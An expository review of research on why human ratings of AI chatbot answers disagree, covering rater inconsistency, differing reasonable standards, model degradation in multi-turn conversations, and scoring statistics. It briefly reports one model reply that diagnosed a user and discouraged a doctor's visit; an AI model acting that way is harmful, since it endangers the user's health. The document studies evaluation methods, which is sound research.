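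A person who gives the same answer two different scores, without having changed standards, must have made at least one mistake. Having one person score an answer twice is therefore a more direct test of error than comparing two people, but researchers in language technology rarely report such repeat scores, according to the systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023). *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that most work assumes a person's labels are stable, although human judgements are rarely consistent over time.

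People are not perfectly consistent even when the task is close to factual. For *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled news articles by topic, then labelled them again without seeing the first labels. Alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80.

Labels that call for interpretation can be much less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the plot, such as "preparation", "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented them.

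If one person's labels match this poorly from one occasion to another, a second person with the same standards would be unlikely to match them better. Low agreement between two people therefore does not by itself show that their standards differ. However, this result comes from a single person and involves myth rather than AI answers. The scheme was also unusually vague, with seven names and no definitions.

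The expert tended to identify much the same sequence of roles each time but start a role one step earlier or later, which also doesn't look like carelessness. In one myth, these one-step shifts happened 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. Shvets considers some of the differing labels equally legitimate readings of the same passage. Similarly, a rater who changes a score from 3 to 4 may have found the choice close. Clearer definitions might help in such cases, though greater care would not.

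A rater who changes criteria can also look inconsistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing consistency without scoring anything twice. If a rater prefers sentence A to B and B to C, the rater should also prefer A to C. But someone might make the first two choices on grammar, then prefer C to A because it is more fluent. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they form a circle because the rater switched criteria, which is easy to do if the instructions only ask for the "better" sentence.

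*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) is the study closest to the rating of AI reasoning, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Shin asked people to rate how faithfully a model's reasoning followed the evidence it was given. Ten raters scored 30 items in Korean, based on a general fact-checking dataset, and three raters scored 200 items in English, based on scientific claims. Kappa was no higher than 0.018 in either group, meaning that raters agreed almost exactly as often as they would by chance.

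Two people rated in both languages, and their scores shifted by 0.8 to 1.4 points between the two sets. Shin takes this as evidence that human judgements of faithfulness are unstable. But the second set differed in language, subject and items, so the scores may have shifted because the reasoning was better or worse, not because the raters were inconsistent. The near-zero agreement between raters is stronger evidence of a problem, although it can't show whether the cause was error, unclear instructions or different standards.

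None of these studies had the same person score the same AI conversation or proof twice, so we still don't know how much a rater's scores for the same response vary.

### How far agreement rises

When annotators compared short answers with a reference, kappa was at least 0.85 even on the least clear dataset. Agreement on conversation ratings usually stays below that level, even after training. In the empathy study, agreement reached it on only one of the ten statements after the practice round, and only for single replies. The best alpha in the ABC-Eval pilots was 0.50.

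Better procedure therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Longer training might reduce the disagreement further, since most of these teams gave raters only a few practice conversations or a single practice round. But if some of the disagreement comes from raters' differing standards, training would remove that part only by teaching everyone to apply the same standards.

Researchers can also raise agreement by measuring something less important. If raters had to fail the dinner conversation whenever a reply broke one of the user's conditions, and pass it otherwise, they would agree nearly every time. But they would also have to pass a model that suggested five dull dishes that didn't go together, as long as none contained nuts.

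Real studies make milder versions of this trade-off. Chen and colleagues told raters to treat highly subjective tasks such as creative writing as ungradable, because no objective standard exists for them. Chebrolu and colleagues excluded three statements about factual plausibility from the final scores after annotators systematically disagreed about them in the practice round. Smith and colleagues adapted their questions from earlier researchers who had tried several wordings and kept the one raters agreed on most. Each decision makes the results more reliable, but a question that raters agree on may not measure what the study is meant to measure.

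Finch and colleagues tested for this problem by checking whether the behaviours in ABC-Eval predicted the overall ratings from students who had talked to the chatbots. On emotional understanding, relevance and consistency, the behaviours generally predicted those ratings better than the corresponding 1-to-5 scores did. Narrow questions can therefore capture much of what users care about. But how well a chatbot used facts was a poor predictor, while violations of common sense were among the best. In these conversations, a rubric that covered only factual accuracy would have missed most of what made the students like or dislike a chatbot. The students were chatting casually, and people seeking medical advice would probably care more about the facts.

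## Second explanation: raters hold different reasonable standards

Two raters can read the same conversation without missing anything and still score it differently because they value different things. One might want a chatbot to answer in two sentences, while the other wants the reasons as well. On this view, many conversations have no single right score, and a majority vote discards the spread of scores, which is useful information about how people will receive the model.

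### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued for this view in *Truth Is a Lie*, drawing on their work with medical text. They asked people which relation a sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence connects gadolinium agents, which doctors use in patients with severe kidney failure, with a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some people chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings look reasonable, and even experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed.

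Aroyo and Welty therefore give each sentence to many people, let them tick more than one relation, and keep all the votes. One sentence drew 13 votes, all for "symptom". Another drew 16 votes spread over eight options, with only five for the most popular. If researchers kept only the winning label, the two sentences would look equally clear. The pattern of votes became stable at about 15 people per sentence, far more than the two or three raters used in many evaluations of AI answers.

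Even the medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. They also tended to mark a relation because they knew it to be true, even when the sentence did not express it, whereas the crowd read more literally.

Aroyo and Welty still label a worker low quality if that person often disagrees with the crowd and rarely agrees with any other individual worker. A minority who read a sentence the same way therefore stay in the data. Aroyo and Welty also leave the least clear sentences out of the calculation.

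Their general claim is that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and close to consensus. This goes too far for factual questions, since Rome would still be the capital of Italy if every rater said Milan. The exception for mathematics also limits how much their view can explain about reasoning. Raters can't decide by vote whether a step in a proof follows, but they can reasonably disagree about how many marks to deduct for a gap.

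Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a narrower claim about "human label variation", meaning plausible differences between the labels people give when they use their best judgement, excluding errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the competing views can't all be valid. Assuming a single correct label makes sense for the capital of Italy, but often not for whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as a reply to someone asking if everything is ok. Plank concedes that separating errors from real variation is a hard problem that researchers have largely overlooked.

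*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) traces disagreement to three sources: people differ in background and values, a text can be ambiguous, and the same person can answer differently as mood and attention change. Differing standards belong to the first source, while the third is within-rater inconsistency.

They also describe polarisation, in which raters split into groups whose members agree with one another but not with the other groups. Independent careless mistakes would be unlikely to produce such groups, but a shared misreading of the instructions could. Polarisation is therefore good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence of differing values.

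Basile and colleagues argue that testing models only on items that raters agree about, as some researchers prefer, would improve the scores while hiding what the task is really like. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

### What divides people who compare AI answers

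Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagreed in two large collections of ratings of AI answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of each answer in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The requests came mostly from real users.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator thought the first answer was significantly better and at least one other thought the second was.

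The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each collection and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each collection. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
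| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair responses, and an annotator who prefers one is guessing what the user wanted.

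Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. This conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators. Most pairs of AI answers differ in length, so to show that length divided the annotators, the researchers would also need to know how often it differed in pairs the annotators agreed on. The researchers also sometimes disagreed with each other when labeling the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

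Disagreement over errors in the answers is harder to classify. Two annotators may both see a mistake but disagree about how much it matters, which is a difference in standards, or one may miss it, which is rater error. In both cases, annotators would have less to disagree about if the model made fewer mistakes.

The length result helps explain why Smith and colleagues' raters did not all choose the wordier chatbot. Some of them may consistently prefer short replies.

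Developers can overlook such people when they train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores. When annotators agreed which of two answers was better, the model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between them. When annotators strongly favoured opposite answers, the predicted gap was still 1.34, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. A chatbot trained on such predictions would learn to give the answer one side prefers, even when annotators strongly disagree.

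Published data can also make raters seem to agree more than they did. The original HelpSteer2 release left out about 2,000 pairs because annotators disagreed too much about them.

### How often several raters all agree

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to rate how human-like a model's replies were in multi-turn conversations. Each expert scored 712 replies as 0 (fatally flawed), 1 (poor) or 2 (good), and all three agreed on 364 of them (51.1%). The experts disagreed about style, the user's emotional state, and how far a reply should go, for example in offering advice. An expert who values emotional support may find a brief reply cold, while one who values personal boundaries may find it tactful.

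Lin and colleagues therefore divide replies into two zones. Replies with unanimous scores form the consensus zone, where an LLM judge has to match the experts. The rest form the divergence zone, where the judge's verdict only has to be reasonable. This avoids penalising a judge for taking one side of a real difference of opinion, but it assumes that experts differ in opinion whenever their scores differ.

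But in one of their own examples from the divergence zone, a model diagnosed the user and discouraged a visit to the doctor. All three experts gave the reply a passing or good score, and only the LLM judge identified the problem. The experts seem to have overlooked a serious fault, which has little to do with their standards.

Agreement looks even lower in UPHELD, the collection of scripted dialogues that Subasic and colleagues built to test conversational ability. The dialogues average about 11 turns. At each turn, five raters compared a model's next line with the one a professional scriptwriter had written, and judged its content, its style and whether it was a reasonable continuation. All five agreed on only about 25% of items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

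The gap between 25% and 51% is partly due to the number of raters. Suppose each rater independently gives the most common score with probability p. The chance that all n raters give it is then pⁿ, which is 0.80³ = 0.51 for three raters with p = 0.80 and 0.76⁵ = 0.25 for five raters with p = 0.76. Raters who are almost equally consistent can therefore produce both figures. The calculation is the same whether a rater departs from the common score because of taste or a mistake, so unanimity rates can't separate the two.

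The UPHELD dialogues also allow little variation among good replies, because most are about practical tasks such as cooking or fixing a printer. When GPT-4o wrote two continuations of the same dialogue, it judged their content similar 93% of the time, compared with 74% for answers to open-ended questions. Raters may instead have disagreed about how much shared content counts as "some overlap", which clearer instructions could fix.

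Raters agreed most where the right verdict was obvious, on control items that were either random lines or reworded versions of the scriptwriter's own line. LLM judges also did better where humans agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, one judge matched the most common human score 34% of the time when only two of the five raters had given that score, and 63% when all five had. Subasic and colleagues treat human disagreement as a measure of difficulty, but a difficult item may still have one right answer.

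Some of the lowest agreement occurs when people interpret indirect speech. In *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators read 300 short scenes and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the kind of indirect speech, such as sarcasm or passive aggression, and all three agreed on 14% of scenes. The annotators were not rating AI answers, but rating a chatbot's empathy requires the same kind of judgement about the user.

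In one scene, a sibling skips a shared chore to go out with friends, and the speaker replies, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." One annotator chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy. Chun and colleagues argue that low agreement is expected because such remarks have several valid readings. Sadness is easy to defend, but the annotator who chose joy probably took the words at face value. Resentment may fit best, but it wasn't on the list of emotions, so annotators had to pick the nearest one available.

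The benchmark records sadness as the correct answer, so a model that answers "surprise" gets no credit, even though a trained annotator also chose it. A split among raters can therefore lower a model's accuracy when researchers choose one label as correct. The models' accuracy was about 25%, and Chun and colleagues compare it with a human figure of only 54%.

### How a forced choice hides agreement

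A rater may also find more than one score acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model disagreement this way in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Each rater has a response set, which contains every rating they consider reasonable for the item. The form requires a single rating, so the rater picks one from the set, and researchers see only that pick. If two raters would both accept a 3 or a 4 and choose at random, they will disagree half the time even though their opinions are identical.

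Suppose two large groups of raters have to say whether a reply is offensive. In the first group, everyone has a firm opinion. In the second, everyone thinks either answer is reasonable, but raters choose "yes" 60% of the time when they have to pick.

| | Firm opinions | Either answer reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 60% | 0% |
| Accept only "no" | 40% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 100% |
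| Choose "yes" on the form | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that two raters choose differently | 48% | 48% |
| Would accept "yes" | 60% | 100% |

Both groups cast the same votes, so any agreement statistic calculated from them is also the same, even though two raters from the first group hold opposing views 48% of the time and two raters from the second never do.

The difference can determine whether a reply is removed. For example, a company might remove any reply that at least 70% of raters could reasonably call offensive. It would keep the reply if its raters were like the first group and remove it if they were like the second.

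Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets from the votes only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that raters are told what to do when more than one rating fits. Adding a "maybe" option would achieve this if raters are told to use it only when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

Asking the same raters again would also help to tell the two groups apart. Barring mistakes, raters in the first group would repeat their votes, while those in the second would change theirs 48% of the time if they chose independently each time. A changed score therefore doesn't prove a mistake, because the rater may have found both scores acceptable from the start.

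### Choosing an LLM judge from forced votes

Researchers often choose an LLM judge by checking how well it matches human votes. Guerdan and colleagues tested whether requiring a single rating leads researchers to choose the wrong judge. They used 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, and eight commercial models as judges. Each model answered both by choosing a single rating and by listing every reasonable one.

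The judge models resolved uncertain cases very differently. When a judge rated a summary's fluency negatively, the chance that it would also have accepted the positive rating ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. Two judges could therefore find the same ratings reasonable and still match the human votes at different rates.

For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first as a judge and Mistral Small seventh when ratings were forced choices. When Guerdan and colleagues compared response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first. On a practical measure, consistency with human decisions about which texts to filter out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 30% lower than Mistral Small. The format did not matter on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, where the same judge ranked first on both a standard forced-choice measure and the practical measure.

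Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in this experiment because the datasets contained only single choices. They assumed how often a person who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one, trying a range of values taken from the LLM judges. When they set this probability below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of votes, did nearly as well as response sets. The experiment therefore shows how badly forced choices can mislead, but not how often they do so with real raters.

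A small study would be enough to find out, since in the simulations 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct most of the problem. But listing every acceptable rating takes raters more effort, and the correction assumes they resolve uncertain cases in broadly the same way.

### When "subjective" excuses a badly written question

The main objection to this explanation is that researchers can call a criterion subjective when they have asked a bad question. Several of its supporters' examples may have this problem. If even experts can't tell "cause" from "side effect" in a sentence, the labels may be at fault, and merging them would end the disagreement. In another of Aroyo and Welty's experiments, raters chose "other" most often across 30 sentences, which Aroyo and Welty took as a sign that the list of relations did not suit the material.

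In listing their three sources of disagreement, Basile and colleagues assume that researchers have defined the task properly. Guerdan and colleagues count an incomplete task definition as one cause of indeterminacy, and their first recommendation is to specify the task fully where possible. Some apparent differences in standards may therefore result from vague instructions, the first explanation.

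Aroyo and Welty answer that more detailed instructions can raise agreement without improving the labels, which they call "perfuming" the scores. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counts as locating her in the capital, though one clear reading is that she has left. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on a label that some of them think is wrong. Higher agreement after the instructions are rewritten is therefore poor evidence that the original disagreement was a defect.

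A better test is to ask raters for every score they would accept. Raters whose acceptable scores don't overlap should discuss the case, then score it again in private, since a junior rater may defer to a senior one who is present.

In the dinner conversation, the model suggests an almond cake for a guest who can't eat nuts. If one rater would accept a 1 or a 2 and another a 2 or a 3, they share an acceptable score, and a forced choice may exaggerate their difference. If the second rater would accept only a 4, discussion can show why. That rater may have forgotten about the nuts, thought that only the first four replies counted, or lacked a fact such as how severe the allergy was. A reminder, a clearer question or the missing fact would bring the scores together. But if the rater knows all this and still thinks that four good replies outweigh one dangerous suggestion, the two raters have different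 standards, and the researchers could make them agree only by deciding how much safety should count.

In MT-Bench, labellers kept their vote in about two-thirds of the cases where they saw GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing. This gives a rough idea of how often disagreement persists after raters see opposing reasons, since some labellers may have kept their vote out of stubbornness and others may have changed a vote that was right. None of these studies of AI answers combined human response sets with discussion, so the share of split votes in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 that reflects different standards is unknown.

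## Third explanation: models do worse in long conversations and hard reasoning

If a model gives worse answers in long conversations and on hard problems, careful raters with identical standards should give it lower scores. The best evidence that models do worse comes from tasks a program can score by running the code or comparing the answer with a known one. A drop in scores on these tasks can't come from strict raters or differences in taste.

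### Splitting one instruction over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, kept the task fixed and changed only how the model received it. They split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises the value of the house by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit their friend Josh made selling his home, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages. The expected answer is $70,000 either way, but a model that answers before the last message has to guess what the house was worth.

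A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. After each reply, it revealed at most one more piece of the problem, whichever best fitted the conversation. The software checked every answer the tested model attempted and counted the best one. A model that received a problem in five pieces therefore had up to five tries, compared with one for the complete instruction.

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so Laban and colleagues added a control in which the model received all the pieces as a list in one message. They ran each version ten times on 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the six tasks had pass-or-fail scoring. Averaging the published scores of the 15 models on those four gives these accuracies:

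| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 72% | 66% | 51% |
| Database queries | 88% | 81% | 36% |
| Calls to software tools | 90% | 89% | 51% |
| Elementary maths | 87% | 86% | 60% |

The new wording made little difference, but spreading the pieces over several turns lowered accuracy by 15 to 45 points compared with the single list. The other two tasks, table captions and summaries, are weaker evidence because their scores came from word overlap with a reference text and from an LLM judge. Across all six tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the complete instruction.

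When Laban and colleagues split 31 complex instructions across just two turns, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 to 49 points. This need not conflict with the MT-Bench votes, where a second turn did not lower agreement. Laban and colleagues argue that tests like MT-Bench overestimate models because each turn is a task that can be graded by itself.

### Best-case ability and reliability

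A model's average score can fall because it can no longer do a task or because it now succeeds only some of the time. Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each instruction to tell these apart. They define "aptitude" as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which reflects how well the model does on a good run, and "unreliability" as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Suppose a model solves the house problem in all ten runs with the complete instruction but in only six with the split one. Its average falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude stays at 100 because its best runs still succeed, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

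Across the 15 models, splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction then differed by about 50 points. So the models could often still do the tasks, but not reliably. But on a pass-or-fail task, two successes in ten runs are usually enough for an aptitude of 100, so a model can keep a high aptitude score while failing most runs.

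Unlike random scatter among raters, this kind of scatter lowers the average. If a model almost always succeeds on complete instructions, its results can only vary downwards.

Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model's output less random. An earlier version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that setting temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8 points. On split instructions, unreliability stayed around 30 points, probably because a small difference in an early reply affects everything that follows.

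Laban and colleagues examined the conversations and found four likely reasons the models did worse. The models proposed full answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers even when they were wrong. They also wrote long replies that added further assumptions, and gave too much weight to the first and last turns. Human raters may also give those turns too much weight.

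Repeating the instruction helps only partly. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% with split instructions and 76.6% when a final message repeated every piece. It scored 90.9% when the first message listed every piece. Its earlier replies are the most likely reason for the remaining gap.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this by deleting those replies. On 107 split database tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% when given the whole conversation and 69.2% when given only the user's messages. It scored 75.7% when another model rebuilt the task from the user's messages and restarted the conversation. But in a customer-service test where the replies held the results of earlier tool calls, every model fell to 0% without them.

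### Whether the simulated user is to blame

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in scores to misunderstood intent rather than weak models. They argue that models get worse at working out what the user wants, but not at carrying it out. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model that lacks a detail makes a reasonable guess instead of repeatedly asking questions, and the simulated user doesn't correct the guess. They also argue that users leave out information no model could recover, so larger models and better training can't close the gap by themselves.

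The point about passive users is fair, since someone who received a profit figure based on an invented sale price would probably object, and the model might then recover. But the claim about missing information does not fit the experiment, because the user has revealed every piece by the last turn and the models do well when they get those pieces all at once. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training on split maths problems also recovered 75% to 100% of the loss.

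Liu and colleagues support their claim by saying that models of every size lose about 60% of their performance, but in Laban and colleagues' results, the models keep about 60% and lose about 40%.

A rater sees a wrong answer whether the model misunderstood the request or could not carry it out. The distinction matters more to developers, who need to know what to fix.

Simulated users can also make mistakes. Laban and colleagues reviewed several hundred conversations by hand and found errors in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%. Other simulators are less reliable. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), 137 of 500 workflows failed with a standard simulator and only 34 with an improved one. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so the assistant was not the main problem. But in *VAmoS Part Deux*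 (2026), a test of voice agents, removing calls spoiled by simulator, grading or platform errors raised the completion rate only from 27.2% to 29.1%.

Even a simulator that makes no mistakes may not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, which should help the model, but objected less often when something went wrong, which may hurt it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made AI agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, and that changing the simulator moved success rates by up to 9 points.

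*SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for real users. But in *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's performance in coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when they replaced a standard simulator with one trained to write like real users. The 39% drop may therefore overstate or understate the drop in real conversations. A direct test would have real people give a model the same task, some in one message and others over several.

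### How far newer models have closed the gap

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used a script instead of a simulated user in its main tests, so no simulator could misstate the task. The user may reveal a detail late, revise one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task (booking the restaurant after finding it). Each type of change happens twice in a conversation. The last message always completes the original task, so the original test can check the final answer. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy.

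| Task | Complete instruction | Details revealed late | Details revised | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 96% | 97% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Search | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Fixing software | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower in maths when Tack and colleagues revealed details late. In the original experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 21 points lower on problems from the same collection. Some of the difference may come from the easier format, since Tack and colleagues revealed details only twice after the first message, while the original experiment usually split the instructions into three to five pieces.

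The 19-point loss in search is harder to interpret because there were only 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 did better with all three types of change than with late details alone. Chance may explain part of that difference. The software results are even less precise because they come from only 50 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% with all three types of change, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%, but GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% because it kept running out of tool calls.

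Task switches hurt performance more than any other change in maths and database queries. When each message restated everything the user currently wanted, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after a switch rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a complete instruction. Losing track of the request therefore explains much, but not all, of the loss.

Laban has also repeated the original experiment with newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance also dropped in question answering, whether or not the model could look up documents.

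So the best models in these tests have nearly closed the gap for simple maths problems revealed over a few turns. They still lose accuracy when the user's goal changes and when they have to search for information, though the evidence for the latter is less certain. Developers have since released stronger models, so the remaining gaps may now be smaller.

### Longer conversations and tool use

*ToolTurns* tests agents on requests that leave out essential details. For example, one user asks when an upcoming big game is. The agent has to find out that the user means the Los Angeles Lakers in October, look up the answer and then handle two follow-up requests. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fulfilled 69.6% of individual requests but fulfilled all three requests in only 39.8% of dialogues.

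Most of that difference arises because all three requests must succeed for the dialogue to count as a success. If each request succeeded independently 69.6% of the time, all three would succeed in 0.696³ = 34% of dialogues. The actual figure is somewhat higher because successes tend to occur in the same dialogues. Opus 4.8's success rate also fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the last. Some of this decline may come from the scoring, because the LLM judge had only the tool results for the current request and could mark an agent down for correctly reusing an earlier result.

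A separate LLM judge scored each dialogue for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. The ranking of the nine agents by quality barely matched their ranking by completed requests (correlation 0.23, where 1 means identical rankings). GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality score but fulfilled only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share. Its few tool calls and coherent replies earned it high marks for efficiency and consistency even when it did not fulfill the request.

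Human annotators also agreed with the LLM judge more on task success (a kappa of 0.68) than on quality (0.53). The kappa for quality gives partial credit for near misses, so the two are not strictly comparable. A conversation's quality score is therefore poor evidence of whether the model completed the task.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses longer conversations, of 12 to 76 turns in Chinese. In one, which resembles the dinner with the nut allergy, the user mentions early on that their couch is covered in cat hair and, more than 40 turns later, asks the model to suggest ten flowers for the home. A model that suggests lilies fails, because lilies are toxic to cats. Other tasks require the model to use the latest of several revised prices, or to hold back a plan until the user has met the conditions for it.

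GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met 77.2% of the requirements, weighted by importance, but met all of them in only 41.1% of responses. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult and distinguished between models, so these figures do not show how often models fail in ordinary conversations. The test also had no single-message versions of the tasks, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation's length.

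Three LLM judges scored most of the tasks against specific requirements. One judge was about 3 to 4 points more lenient than the others, but any two judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.98. This fits a difference in leniency, which should change the scores but not the rankings. A low score from one strict judge is little evidence that a model is weak, but a model that ranks low with every judge is probably weaker at these tasks.

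Ye and colleagues also compare their test with earlier ones. MultiChallenge (2025) covers four recurring problems in multi-turn conversation and scores each response against its own list of criteria, but its conversations have at most 20 turns. In Multi-IF (2024), which tests whether models keep following instructions over three turns, the best model's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7%.

### Hard reasoning

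Hard problems can lower a model's accuracy more when the request changes during the conversation. Some of the database questions in Tack and colleagues' study require specialist knowledge, which the test can supply as a hint. Removing the hint lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 3.6% when the model received the complete question at once and by 9.0% when the request changed along the way.

Extra reasoning before answering helps some models. In Ye and colleagues' test, switching on a "thinking" mode raised scores by 7.1 to 14.0 points in the five model families that offered one. It helped least when the right response was to hold back. But in the original split-instruction experiment, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much accuracy as the other models. They also wrote longer replies, which left more room for wrong assumptions.

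Wrong final answers are no longer a good explanation of low scores in elementary maths. Each of the nine models in Tack and colleagues' study answered between 95.5% and 99% of the problems correctly when given the complete question, although these checks cover only the final number.

A full proof is a stricter test because one bad step can spoil it. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete a ten-step proof correctly about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). A fully correct proof can't reach a wrong answer, so a model's success rate on full proofs can't exceed its final-answer accuracy on the same problems. How much lower it is depends on how often the model reaches a right answer through a bad argument. To measure this, graders have to mark the answer and the argument separately, as they do in IMProofBench.

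### Why middling answers divide raters

Weak answers lower scores, and they can also lower agreement between raters. Suppose two raters share the same standards but are sometimes unsure, and each passes a given answer with probability p. If they decide independently, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 9.5% for an excellent answer (p = 0.95) or a terrible one (p = 0.05), but 50% for a borderline one (p = 0.5). Raters should therefore disagree most about middling answers, which we can check against physicians' ratings of AI answers.

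Raters will thus disagree more when a model slips from excellent to middling, and less when it slips from middling to terrible. The second case would fit the high agreement on maths in the German votes.

Many multi-turn conversations are only partly successful. In the *ToolTurns* dialogues that Claude Opus 4.8 did not fully complete, it still fulfilled about one and a half of the three requests on average. As with the dinner conversation, raters may differ over how much credit such a dialogue deserves. The split-instruction experiment avoids this problem by counting only the best attempt, but a person reading the same conversation would also see the earlier wrong answers and have to decide how much they matter.

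If middling answers are the main cause of disagreement, raters using the same instructions should agree more as models improve. But if raters prefer different lengths or styles, they may still disagree when every answer is correct.

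## Fourth explanation: scoring rules and agreement statistics lower the numbers

When one bad turn fails a whole conversation, it can score lower than a single answer even if the model replies just as well at every turn and the raters are just as careful. Measured agreement can also fall even if raters make mistakes at the same rate, because kappa and similar statistics depend on the share of answers that pass.

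### When every turn has to pass

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of giving a good reply on each turn, independent of the other turns. If a conversation passes only when every reply is good, the pass rate drops quickly as conversations get longer.

| Turns in the conversation | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that pass | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |

The same arithmetic applies to the ten-step proof. If each step is right 97% of the time, all ten are right only 74% of the time.

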